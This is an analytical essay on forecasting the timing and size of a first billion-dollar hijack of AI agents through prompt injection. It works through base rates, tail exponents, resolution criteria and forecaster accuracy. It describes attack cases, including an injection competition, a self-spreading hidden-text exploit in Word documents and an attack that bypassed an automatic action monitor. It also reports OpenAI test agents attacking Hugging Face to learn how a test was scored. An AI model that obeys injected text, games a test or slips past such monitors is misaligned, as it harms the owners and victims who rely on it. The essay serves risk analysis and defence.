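| Amodei: a swarm could take over the internet | March to September 2027 | Too vague |
| O'Reilly: AI's "SolarWinds moment" | None | Too vague |

These predictions are easier to check than the older warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor, which almost never had a date. Willison and the State of AI Report also publish their misses, which few of the older warners did. But none of the eight predictions includes a probability, so we can't give any of them a Brier score.

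The commercial interest has hardly changed since the 1990s. Forrester's text goes straight from the breach to its own security framework, AEGIS, and ends by inviting clients to book a guidance session. *In 2027, "the agent did it" stops being an excuse* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports predictions about agents' access and accountability that SailPoint, which sells software for controlling who has access to what, published in November 2026. *SpyCloud Warns of AI and Identity Threats in 2027* (Underhill, 2026) reports that SpyCloud, which sells protection against stolen passwords, expects trouble from stolen AI credentials. Each company expects more of the problem it sells a remedy for. They may both be right, but neither loses much if it's wrong. A month before the deadline for the 2026 predictions, *5 Bold Predictions for AI Agent Security in 2027* (Jungco, 2026) had already collected experts' views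 on rogue agents and gaps in insurance.

### One weakness in many agents

The best argument that agents make the old record a poor guide is that so many of them share a model. Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent that has a 1% chance per year of a hijack costing $1 million. If each company has its own separate weaknesses, about ten will be hijacked in a typical year, and only about one year in 23,000 will pass without a hijack. If all 1,000 share a single weakness, 99 years out of 100 will pass without a hijack, and in the other year the companies will lose $1 billion together. The average loss is $10 million a year in both cases. But in the second case there is a 90% chance of going ten years in a row without a hijack, even though a loss big enough for Johansmeyer's list will eventually come.

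Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. The best evidence on where comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Some strategies worked for many different tasks and on models from different companies. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models also worked on others at rates of 44% to 81%, while attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on stronger ones. An attacker who beats the most robust model can therefore attack much of the rest of the market with little extra effort. Robustness depended more on a model's family and how its developer had trained it than on how capable it was.

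The four hijacks that researchers demonstrated within ten days in July 2026 support the same conclusion, since Constantin traces them all to one underlying flaw.

But computers have shared weaknesses before. In 2004 most of the world's PCs ran Windows, which is a large part of why worms like MyDoom could spread so far. If agents bring back that uniformity, the record from 1998 to 2004 becomes more relevant, and the calmer record since 2009 may mislead. Companies also give their agents different permissions, so the same hostile text might empty a wallet at one firm and achieve nothing at another.

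Sharing a model can also make it easier to protect its users. When a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can block an attack for all its customers at once, whereas PC owners in 2004 had to install updates themselves. But a complete fix isn't always available. In July 2026 the researcher Håkon Måløy showed that hidden text in a Word document could make Microsoft's assistant copy that text into new documents, and from there into others. Microsoft had known for 144 days by then, but according to Willison it still had no fix for the whole class of attack.

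Måløy's demonstration is close to the worm that Willison fears. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks that both parts of such a worm now exist, text that hijacks an agent and an agent that will pass the text on. OpenAI's test agents had already steered one another with messages. If assistants with different owners did the same by email or in shared documents, the text could spread without further help from its author.

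Green's worm wouldn't need to carry a model, because every agent it reached would already have one. Some specialists have dismissed the idea of AI spreading across the internet, but they were responding to the claim that a model could copy itself. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, had said that people couldn't unplug a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that such models need machines that are "functionally supercomputers" and exist only in data centres, according to Johnson. His objection is convincing for the largest models.

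Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has a more useful objection. He said Amodei's was "not a credible warning" because Amodei doesn't explain how the attack would work, how the hijacked network would survive or how it would escape the police. A worm made of text would have particular trouble surviving, because it would have to pass through the computers of a few AI companies, any of which could look for it and block it.

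If a single hostile text made agents at dozens of unrelated companies do the same damage before the developer could block it, that would largely establish that the old record is a poor guide to AI agents. No such case is publicly known. If several widely shared weaknesses were discovered and developers fixed each one within hours, the similarity between agents would look more like a protection than a danger.

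### Whether models can tell data from instructions

Willison (2025) wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that prompt injection works because models can't reliably tell instructions from data. They still can't, but they have become much harder to fool.

| Test in 2026 | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition, 13 models | More than 271,000 | 3.2% overall, 0.5% to 8.5% by model |
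| Emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 | About 6,000 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 720 | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review | 720 | 5.83% |
| Three recent Claude models, checks bypassed | 720 each | 0.09% |
| The same three models in auto mode | 720 each | None |
| Rehberger's attack on Claude Code in auto mode | Not stated | About 80% |

Participants in the competition could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker normally can't, and this made attacks easier. But the rules also made success harder, because an attack only counted if it met requirements about staying hidden.

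In a less formal email test, Fernando Irarrázaval hid a secret in an OpenClaw assistant and challenged the public to extract it. About 2,000 people tried and failed. Willison was impressed, but said he still wouldn't use an agent where a hijack could do irreversible damage. Arithmetic supports his caution, because even if one email in 2,000 could get through, there would be a 5% chance of 6,000 failures in a row. At that rate, someone who sent the same email to a million such assistants would hijack about 500.

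The middle four rows come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. Auto mode, the feature Anthropic was promoting, has a second AI system check each action before the agent takes it. The models resisted nearly all the attacks even without auto mode, so the test shows almost nothing about auto mode's effect on prompt injection. A rate of 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, and auto mode reduced that to none.

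The zero successes are also weaker evidence than they look. The testers tried 72 scenarios ten times each, but repeated tries at the same scenario aren't independent tests. If attacks worked in 4% of all possible scenarios, there would still be a 5% chance of finding no successes in 72 scenarios. The testers had also designed the attacks to beat an older Claude model, whereas a serious attacker would adapt to the current one.

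On 8 August Willison said he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. Less than three weeks later, Rehberger announced an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. The attack led the agent to run a hostile program hidden among downloaded files. In a few runs the agent noticed the program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

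Willison later acknowledged that this wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because the agent never obeyed an instruction planted by the attacker. The attacker still ended up in control, so it would count as an agent compromise. Even a model that separated data from instructions perfectly could be hijacked this way.

Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell helps explain how attacks can become rarer while the flaw remains. Developers label each piece of text to show whether it comes from the user, the developer or the model's own reasoning. The study found that the text's style influenced models more than its label did. Hostile text that imitated a model's reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, and 10% of the time after the researchers reworded it in a different style. Developers can lower the success rate by training a model to distrust particular styles, but a new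 style may still work.

Finding out whether the flaw still matters would require skilled attackers to study the newest version of an agent and then try to beat it, in a test funded by someone other than the developer. If they kept failing over several releases, this argument that the old record is a poor guide would be much weaker. Rehberger's attack is one rough example of such a test, and its result supports the pessimists.

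### Permissions, speed and recovery

A bookkeeper who falls for a fake invoice usually makes one bad payment, but an AI agent with standing access to the bank account could make hundreds before anybody looked. After the attack on its servers, Hugging Face similarly concluded that ordinary weaknesses do defenders more harm when attackers work at machine speed.

The specialists quoted by Johnson think companies can manage this with familiar methods. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends watching what agents do, limiting their permissions and looking for unusual behaviour. He accepts that this sacrifices some speed and capability. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, of the security company SentinelOne, says people are using the recent hacks as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments" that go from an AI that can hack everything to one that kills everyone.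 *AI as Normal Technology* argues more generally that AI is a tool like electricity or the internet, and that we can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Guerrero-Saade is right that the ability to break into computers is a long way from the ability to kill everybody. But a $1 billion theft through hijacked agents would be a disaster by most standards, and it would involve none of the steps he doubts. Hartman's argument is more relevant to that kind of loss, but he mostly shows that good controls exist, and it is harder to know whether people will use them.

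Asking a person to approve each step doesn't work very well. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Automatic checks can keep up with agents even though people can't, so speed alone is a weaker reason to discount the old record than it seems. The 11% that auto mode missed still matters, because Rehberger's attack shows that a determined attacker can look for those cases.

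Fixed limits are more dependable because they don't rely on a model's judgement. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a "lockdown mode" for ChatGPT, which restricts the outgoing connections that a hijacked agent could use to send out private data. But OpenAI's head of security said the mode is "not meant for everyone", since it makes the product less useful. People who already know they are at risk are the most likely to use it.

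Backups work as well for agents as for anything else, but they cannot undo a data theft or a cryptocurrency payment. Agents often have access to sensitive data and cryptocurrency, so their owners may recover less than the victims of the old worms did.

Insurers could find out who is right by recording, for every claim involving an agent, what the agent could read, whom it could contact and which fixed limits applied. If nearly all the expensive hijacks involved agents with wide access and no fixed limits, the old remedies would still work, and the problem would be persuading companies to adopt them. Hartman would be wrong if well-restricted agents caused losses just as large.

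### Cheap attacks and old motives

The campaign of autumn 2026 cost the attackers about $50 for each company they breached. Many small firms weren't worth attacking when attackers had to pay skilled people, but nearly all of them are at that price. This should make attacks more frequent. It doesn't obviously make the largest ones larger, because a thousand separate break-ins at small firms may cause smaller losses than one worm. The old record is therefore a poor guide to the number of attacks, and shared models also make it a poor guide to their size.

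Those who expect continuity reply that defenders use AI too and have some advantages. A software company, for example, can search its own source code for flaws before anyone else sees it. But the outages of November 2026 suggest that finding a flaw isn't enough, because defenders must also repair it without breaking something. Attackers don't have that worry, and they can exploit the flaw on any computer that hasn't yet received the repair.

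AI agents have changed attackers' motives less than they have changed how easy attacks are. Agents don't give China a better reason to start a war, and thieves still have to turn stolen data into money. So Gartzke's argument about why states hold back applies as well as it did in 2013. But states didn't carry out most of the costliest events on Johansmeyer's list, and someone like ILOVEYOU's creator now needs much less skill to do damage.

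Attacks that no one told an agent to make are the clearest exception. OpenAI's agents mostly joined the attack on Hugging Face to find out how a test was scored, a motive that people studying human attackers would not have considered. Fear of retaliation or prison doesn't restrain an agent as it does a government or a thief, so the long absence of a cyber Pearl Harbor is little reassurance about attacks of this kind.

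Total losses will be a better test of whether the old record still applies than the number of attacks. If insurers' claims per policy stay roughly flat through 2027 while agent-run attacks multiply, agents will mostly have replaced human hackers or gone after victims with little to lose. If claims per policy rise nearly as fast as attacks, the loss rate since 2009 will be badly out of date.

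## Estimating when a first major agent compromise will come and how large it will be

Nobody will know insurers' claims for 2027 until 2028, but a company that wants to let an agent pay its bills has to judge the risk now. To make a forecast, it can define an exact question, then estimate how many agent compromises will happen and what share of them will be very large.

### Writing the question

Here is a question that a stranger could settle in 2030:

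> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, will an outsider take control of, or steer, AI agents that other people run, and so cause direct losses of at least $1 billion in a single campaign?

The resolution criteria would have to add at least these rules:

- An outsider is a person or group acting without the permission of the agent's owner.
- An agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by making payments or deleting files, even if a person approves some of the steps.
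- The agent itself must carry out a harmful step. Stealing its keys and using them directly doesn't count.
- Direct losses are stolen money, ransoms, repairs and business lost within 90 days. Falls in share prices don't count.
- Losses at different victims belong to one campaign if the same attacker or the same hostile text caused them within 30 days.
- By 30 June 2030, the victim, the agent's developer, a court or a government agency must confirm that an outsider steered the agent. One of them, or an insurer, must publish an estimate of the loss.

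Without the rule about share prices, a frightening headline about a hijacked agent could settle the question just by driving down share prices. American technology companies lost about $1 trillion in market value in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. The question allows an extra six months for confirmation because investigators often need that long to work out what happened.

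When we test the wording on what is publicly known about 2025 and 2026, changing one or two clauses can reverse the answer.

| Version of the question | Answer for 2025–2026 |
|---|---|
| As written, with a $1 billion threshold | No |
| Threshold of $10 million | No |
| Threshold of $100,000 | Yes: aixbt |
| Threshold of $10 million, and using an agent's stolen keys counts | Probably yes: Salesloft Drift |
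| Threshold of $10 million, and agent-run attacks count | Probably yes: the campaign of autumn 2026 |

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about AI-enabled attacks by states is a good model for the clause on confirmation, because it lists who may attribute an attack, from G20 governments to named security companies. It is less careful about the role of AI. A credible report that calls an attack "AI-assisted" is enough, so the outcome can depend on a journalist's wording. The question also excludes disruption caused solely by defensive measures. Under a rule like that, the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 might not have counted, because the ransomware hit the company's office computers and the company itself stopped the flow of fuel. An owner who discovers a hijack may well switch off every agent in the firm, so a question about agents should say whether the business lost that way counts,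 and the rules above do count it.

### A rate from almost no events

No publicly known hijack of an agent has cost $10 million, but that doesn't make the chance zero. The usual remedy is a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

chance next time = (events + 1) / (trials + 2)

With no such compromise in two years, the chance of one in the third year is 25%. Counting Drift as a compromise, or starting the record in 2023, gives a different figure.

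| Record used | Years with a compromise over $10 million | Chance for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026, without Drift | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| 2025–2026, with Drift | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| 2023–2026, without Drift | 0 of 4 | 17% |

A worse problem is that Laplace's rule also gives a 25% chance to a hijack costing $1 billion and to one costing $1 trillion, because neither has happened. The rule starts at 50% before any evidence comes in, and two years without such a hijack lower that only to 25%.

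Forecasters have the same difficulty with other rare disasters. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, compared several ways to estimate the chance of a solar storm as large as the one in 1859, the biggest on record. Fitting a curve to recent, smaller storms and extending it gave 0.7% per decade. Laplace's rule gave 11.3%, and reconstructions of much older storms gave 6.4%. The group preferred the higher figures, partly because the 1859 storm would be surprising if the first method were right.

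We can extend a curve for agents too, though from a single data point. The aixbt theft is the only well-documented hijack in two years that cost more than $100,000. If the tail exponent is 1, one in 100 such hijacks would cost more than $10 million, so the chance of one that large is about 0.5% a year, a fiftieth of what Laplace's rule gives. The lower estimate at least takes the size of past losses into account, but it would be far too low if most companies don't disclose their losses or never notice that their agent was hijacked.

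### Counting agents instead of years

Both calculations treat 2025 and 2027 as equally dangerous years, although far more agents will be at work in 2027. Road-safety statisticians avoid this mistake by counting deaths per mile driven. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) argues that the risk from agents should likewise be measured per action, such as a refund, a payment or a change to a database.

Nobody publishes a count of such actions, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough substitute. It combines several measures of how much people use advanced AI, and several of how often it goes wrong. From 2023 to 2025, usage grew by about 350% a year and incidents by about 100% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80% over the whole period. The rate still fell when any one source was left out. But the data cover only three years, and the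 incidents include lawsuits, press reports and banned accounts, mostly involving consumer chatbots. The paper describes its evidence as too noisy for strong conclusions, and that evidence is an even weaker guide to hijacked agents.

The figures still show how much exposure matters. When no event has happened yet, a version of Laplace's rule for continuous exposure is:

chance = new exposure / (past exposure + new exposure)

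Measured in years, the chance is 1/(2 + 1), or 33%. Now suppose the use of agents grows by 350% a year, so each year has 4.5 times as much as the one before. If 2025 counts as 1 unit, 2026 has 4.5 and 2027 has about 20. 2027 then has almost four times as much use as 2025 and 2026 combined, and the chance rises to 20.25/25.75, or 79%. If the danger per use also keeps falling as it did for AI in general, the chance is 57%.

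The same adjustments raise the estimate based on the aixbt theft from 0.5% to between 1% and 4%. The two methods still give very different estimates. The lower one deserves more weight because it accounts for how small the known losses have been, but it relies on a single theft, and hidden cases would raise it. About 10% is a reasonable starting estimate for the probability of a confirmed hijack in 2027 that costs more than $10 million.

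The size of a loss depends as much on what the compromised agents are permitted to do as on how many there are. A million shopping agents that can each spend $200 can lose at most $200 million, while fifty agents in corporate treasuries that can each move $20 million could lose $1 billion. Anyone forecasting a billion-dollar loss should therefore count the agents that can reach large sums or destroy valuable data, and ignore most of the rest.

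### Building a rate from its parts

Another way to estimate a rate is to multiply its causes. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of attack in which people use AI. Each model multiplies four factors:

1. the number of attackers
2. the attempts each one makes in a year
3. the chance that an attempt succeeds
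4. the harm done by a success

The third factor is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete every step. If an attack has five steps and each works 80% of the time once the previous one has succeeded, the whole attack works 33% of the time.

For one of the nine models, on ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, nine security specialists estimated how much AI would raise each factor. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Language models playing the part of experts gave probabilities similar to the specialists', but their quantities were much lower, sometimes by as much as 70%. The specialists' estimates of the increase in total risk were higher, in some cases more than ten times the language models' estimates. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and say nobody should read them as forecasts.

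Their models cover agent-run attacks, but the method also works for agent compromise. Suppose 10,000 agents can pay large invoices, each reads 20 hostile texts a year, and one text in 1,000 hijacks the agent. That makes 200 hijacks a year. If one in ten costs more than $1 million, there are 20 such losses a year.

Every number in that calculation is invented, and small errors in several factors add up. If each of the four factors is typically off by a factor of three, the result will typically be off by a factor of nine, even after some of the errors cancel out. But the method lets people who disagree about the answer find out which factor they disagree about and measure it.

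### Combining frequency and size

Suppose there are 20 agent compromises costing more than $1 million in 2027, 40 in 2028 and 80 in 2029. These numbers are illustrative. No publicly known hijack has yet cost $1 million, so the example assumes that things get much worse quickly.

That makes 140 compromises in three years. The heavy-tail formula gives the share that would cost more than $1 billion, which is 1,000 times the threshold. With an exponent of 1, the share is one in 1,000:

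- expected number over $1 billion: 140 × 0.001 = 0.14
- chance of at least one: 1 − e^(−0.14) = 13%

The second line assumes that the compromises are independent of one another. Other exponents give very different answers.

| Tail exponent | Share over $1 billion | Expected number in three years | Chance of at least one | Size that the largest loss has an even chance of exceeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
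| 0.7 | 0.79% | 1.1 | 67% | $2 billion |
| 1.0 | 0.10% | 0.14 | 13% | $200 million |
| 1.3 | 0.013% | 0.018 | 2% | $59 million |

In the example, the number of compromises doubles every year, so four-sevenths of the expected billion-dollar losses fall in 2029. With an exponent of 1, the chance of such a loss is 2% in 2027, 4% in 2028 and 8% in 2029. Someone who saw no such loss in 2027 or 2028 would have learned very little about 2029.

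The exponent matters more than the count because the formula applies it across a thousandfold range of sizes. Doubling the number of compromises from 140 to 280 raises the chance from 13% to 24%. Lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.7 has the same effect as multiplying the number of compromises by eight. For a threshold of $10 million, ten times the starting point, the same change in the exponent would only double the expected number of compromises that large.

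The exponent is also harder to estimate. After the first 20 compromises, an estimate of 1 would have a 95% range of roughly 0.56 to 1.44, so the chance of a billion-dollar loss within the three years could be anywhere from under 1% to about 94%. With all 140 compromises, the range for the exponent would narrow to about 0.83 to 1.17, and the range for the chance of such a loss to between 4% and 36%.

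A forecaster who is unsure of the exponent should average the chances given by the plausible values rather than use only the middle one. If 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 are equally likely, the average chance is 27%, about twice the 13% for an exponent of 1. Uncertainty about the exponent raises the forecast because the chance can rise much further above 13% than it can fall below it.

There are reasons to expect either kind of tail. Exponents near 1 fit past cyber losses quite well, and the largest losses would be rarer if agents had spending limits or automatic checks that stopped a hijacked agent after a few payments. But Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst AI incidents are getting worse. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google over false claims by its AI search feature, saying they had cost the company tens of millions of dollars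 in contracts. Neither case involved an outside attacker, but together they suggest that losses grow as people rely on AI for more important things.

Two models from GovAI, a research organisation, suggest what the largest AI-enabled cyberattacks might cost. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts about AI that helps attackers write data-damaging worms. With such AI, their median estimate of expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. That is at least as much as the yearly average for all the catastrophes on Johansmeyer's list, though GovAI stresses that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary.

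The other model, GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, examined an attack costing $100 billion. It found no single technical obstacle, and the hard part would be coordinating different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, such an attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times the disruption any cyberattack on a grid has caused. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine is consistent with that ratio. The difficulty of coordination is less reassuring now that hundreds of OpenAI's test agents have worked together against Hugging Face. But they attacked one company, and nobody has shown that agents can do the same against hundreds of well-guarded substations.

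### When compromises aren't independent

The 13% estimate depends on hijacks being independent of each other, which they aren't if many agents share a weakness. The formula would also miss a single attack that caused 1,000 losses of $1 million each, because it covers only individual losses that are enormous.

The simplest fix is to estimate the risk from shared weaknesses separately. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a shared weakness causes total losses of $1 billion or more, or about a 6% chance over three years. The table shows the chance of a billion-dollar loss of either kind.

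| Tail exponent | Independent compromises only | With a 2% yearly risk from a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 67% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 13% | 18% |
| 1.3 | 2% | 8% |

If individual losses have a thin tail, most of the danger comes from the shared weakness. The rule about campaigns matters here because a question that treated every victim as a separate event would leave out that danger entirely.

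The 2% is invented, and there is little to base a better figure on. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so a flaw in one company's model could affect a large part of the market. They also give reasons for a lower figure. Most developers of AI applications keep a rival company's model as a backup, and developers rebuild so much of the software every few months that old flaws don't last long. A backup helps if the main model stops working, but not if an attacker steers the main model without anyone noticing. Trout and colleagues also found no case in which a self-spreading prompt had caused a major loss.

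For now, insurers often limit AI cover to tens of millions of dollars and exclude failures at the companies that supply the models, so a billion-dollar loss would fall mostly on the victims.

### Whose estimates to trust

Somebody has to supply the invented numbers in these examples. The obvious candidates are security experts, forecasters with good records, and AI systems.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included experts in the subjects and "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. The two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual members of the two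 groups did not beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was considerably better than a typical individual's.

The groups differed more on AI. Both underestimated its progress, but superforecasters did so by more. Across four tests of AI ability, they had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress, however. Epoch AI found that forecasters surveyed about 2025 had expected a score of 88% on a well-known programming test, but the best model reached 81%.

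This suggests using different sources for different parts of a forecast of agent compromise. Superforecasters or a simple formula should be as good as anyone at estimating the base rate. Experts are the better choice for estimating how quickly agents will improve, and people who run agents know best what their agents are allowed to do. Whoever is asked, taking the median of several people's answers is better than picking the most impressive person.

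None of this evidence is about large, rare losses. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on disasters by 2100, so we can't use people's records on short-term questions to decide whose estimate of a catastrophe to believe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, also lists as an open question whether superforecasters can estimate how much AI helps with a particular step of a cyberattack.

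AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI bots on Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Choosing the bots carefully mattered, because a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points.

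A second comparison gave a similar result. In July 2026 Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, though the human forecasts dated from 2024. *The copier line*, a critique of that benchmark, raises a good objection about the questions taken from prediction markets. Forecasters could see the market price, and none of the 527 it examined had demonstrably beaten it. A system can score well on such questions by copying the crowd's forecast, but this doesn't help it predict events for which no such forecast exists.

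Still, bots cost little to run. A company could have ten of them update their forecasts on 100 small questions about agents every week, which no panel of experts would agree to do. But neither bots nor people have past cases of a billion-dollar hijack to learn from.

### Forecasts that are still open

None of these open forecasts asks about an agent compromise. The last column shows the steady yearly risk that would produce each probability.

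| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, late 2025 | A cyberattack on AI systems causes a significant US blackout before 2028 | 11% | 5% |
| Metaculus, late 2025 | An AI malfunction causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032 | 80% | 23% |
| Metaculus, late 2025 | An AI malfunction causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032 | 40% | 8% |
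| Panel of AI experts, late 2025 | AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 | 21% | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, mid-2026 | An AI-driven event causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | 62% | 4% |
| Its superforecasters, mid-2026 | The same | 70% | 5% |
| Samotsvety, about 2024 | AI causes more than a million deaths in one year within ten years | 10% | 1% |

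The first is the closest to the subject. Metaculus forecasters gave it 11% with a little over two years left. No such blackout is known to have happened, and only about 13 months remain, so the same yearly risk now implies about 6%. The probability on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about attacks by states also fell, from 15% in early 2026 to 4% at the deadline.

The forecasts are not very consistent with each other. The Metaculus question about 1,000 deaths requires a malfunction and sets much higher thresholds than the question in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers AI-driven events with as few as 50 deaths. The event in the Metaculus question should therefore be less likely in any given year, yet its yearly probability is higher. The two groups of forecasters may expect the risk to change over time in different ways, but they probably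 also disagree about how high it is.

The 21% comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds and showed them one another's reasoning between rounds. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The estimate fell to 12% if companies and governments took sensible, affordable precautions. The category includes biological and nuclear weapons, so only part of the 21% is about hacking. Even so, 21% is high compared with the roughly 5% over five years implied by a 1% yearly risk of a $100 billion cyberattack. The experts also gave all 24 risks in the survey at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with precautions, which suggests that many were reluctant to write down very small numbers. Saeri and colleagues say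 that the percentages summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies.

### What should change the estimate

Ideally, a forecast should be tested before a billion-dollar loss occurs. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, the analyst Chris Adams recommends asking about things that can be counted regularly. He finds it less useful to ask "Will there be a drone strike?" than to ask how many drones Americans will register. For agents, the most useful counts are those used directly in the calculation.

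| Indicator | How it should move the estimate |
|---|---|
| Twice as many agents can make large payments without approval | Double the expected number of compromises |
| Independent attackers succeed half as often against the newest agents | Halve it, unless attackers make more attempts |
| About 20% of hijacks over $1 million also exceed $10 million | Lower the exponent towards 0.7 |
| Only about 5% do | Raise it towards 1.3 |
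| One hostile text does damage at dozens of unrelated companies | Raise the risk from shared weaknesses several times over |
| More agents depend on the same model or payment service | Raise the same risk a little |
| Published reports of AI incidents double | Raise the expected number only slightly |

The share of hijacks over $1 million that also pass $10 million is the most valuable of these, because it gives evidence about the exponent long before anyone loses $1 billion. With an exponent of 1, the share should be about 10%. Telling exponents apart still takes many hijacks. If four of the first 20 hijacks over $1 million passed $10 million, that would favour an exponent of 0.7 over 1 by only about 2.4 to 1. If 28 of the first 140 did, it would favour 0.7 by about 500 to 1.

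If one hostile text worked at dozens of companies, that single event would be strong evidence of a higher risk, even if the losses were small. The 2% estimate in the example should then rise to perhaps 10% a year and stay there until developers had dealt with several similar attacks, each within hours.

Test results, like incidents, can change the estimate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of different events so that new evidence about one updates the others. If a test showed that agents had become harder to hijack, for example, the network would calculate how much to lower the expected number of losses. It would also stop a forecaster from counting the same evidence twice, once as a test result and again as a press report about the test.

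Most news justifies a smaller update. Joseph Matveyenko, the most accurate forecaster in a small RAND tournament, starts with the base rate and then moves gradually. When news seems to justify going from 20% to 80%, he might at first go only to 40%. This is sensible for early reports about AI hacks because the first account of who steered the agent is often wrong.

The main obstacle is that hardly anyone collects the most useful figures. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks what share of agents depends on the same models, cloud companies and tools. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that neither mention nor exclude them, so a claims department may record a payment made by a hijacked agent as ordinary fraud. Insurers could fix this fairly cheaply by asking on the claim form whether an AI agent made the payment.
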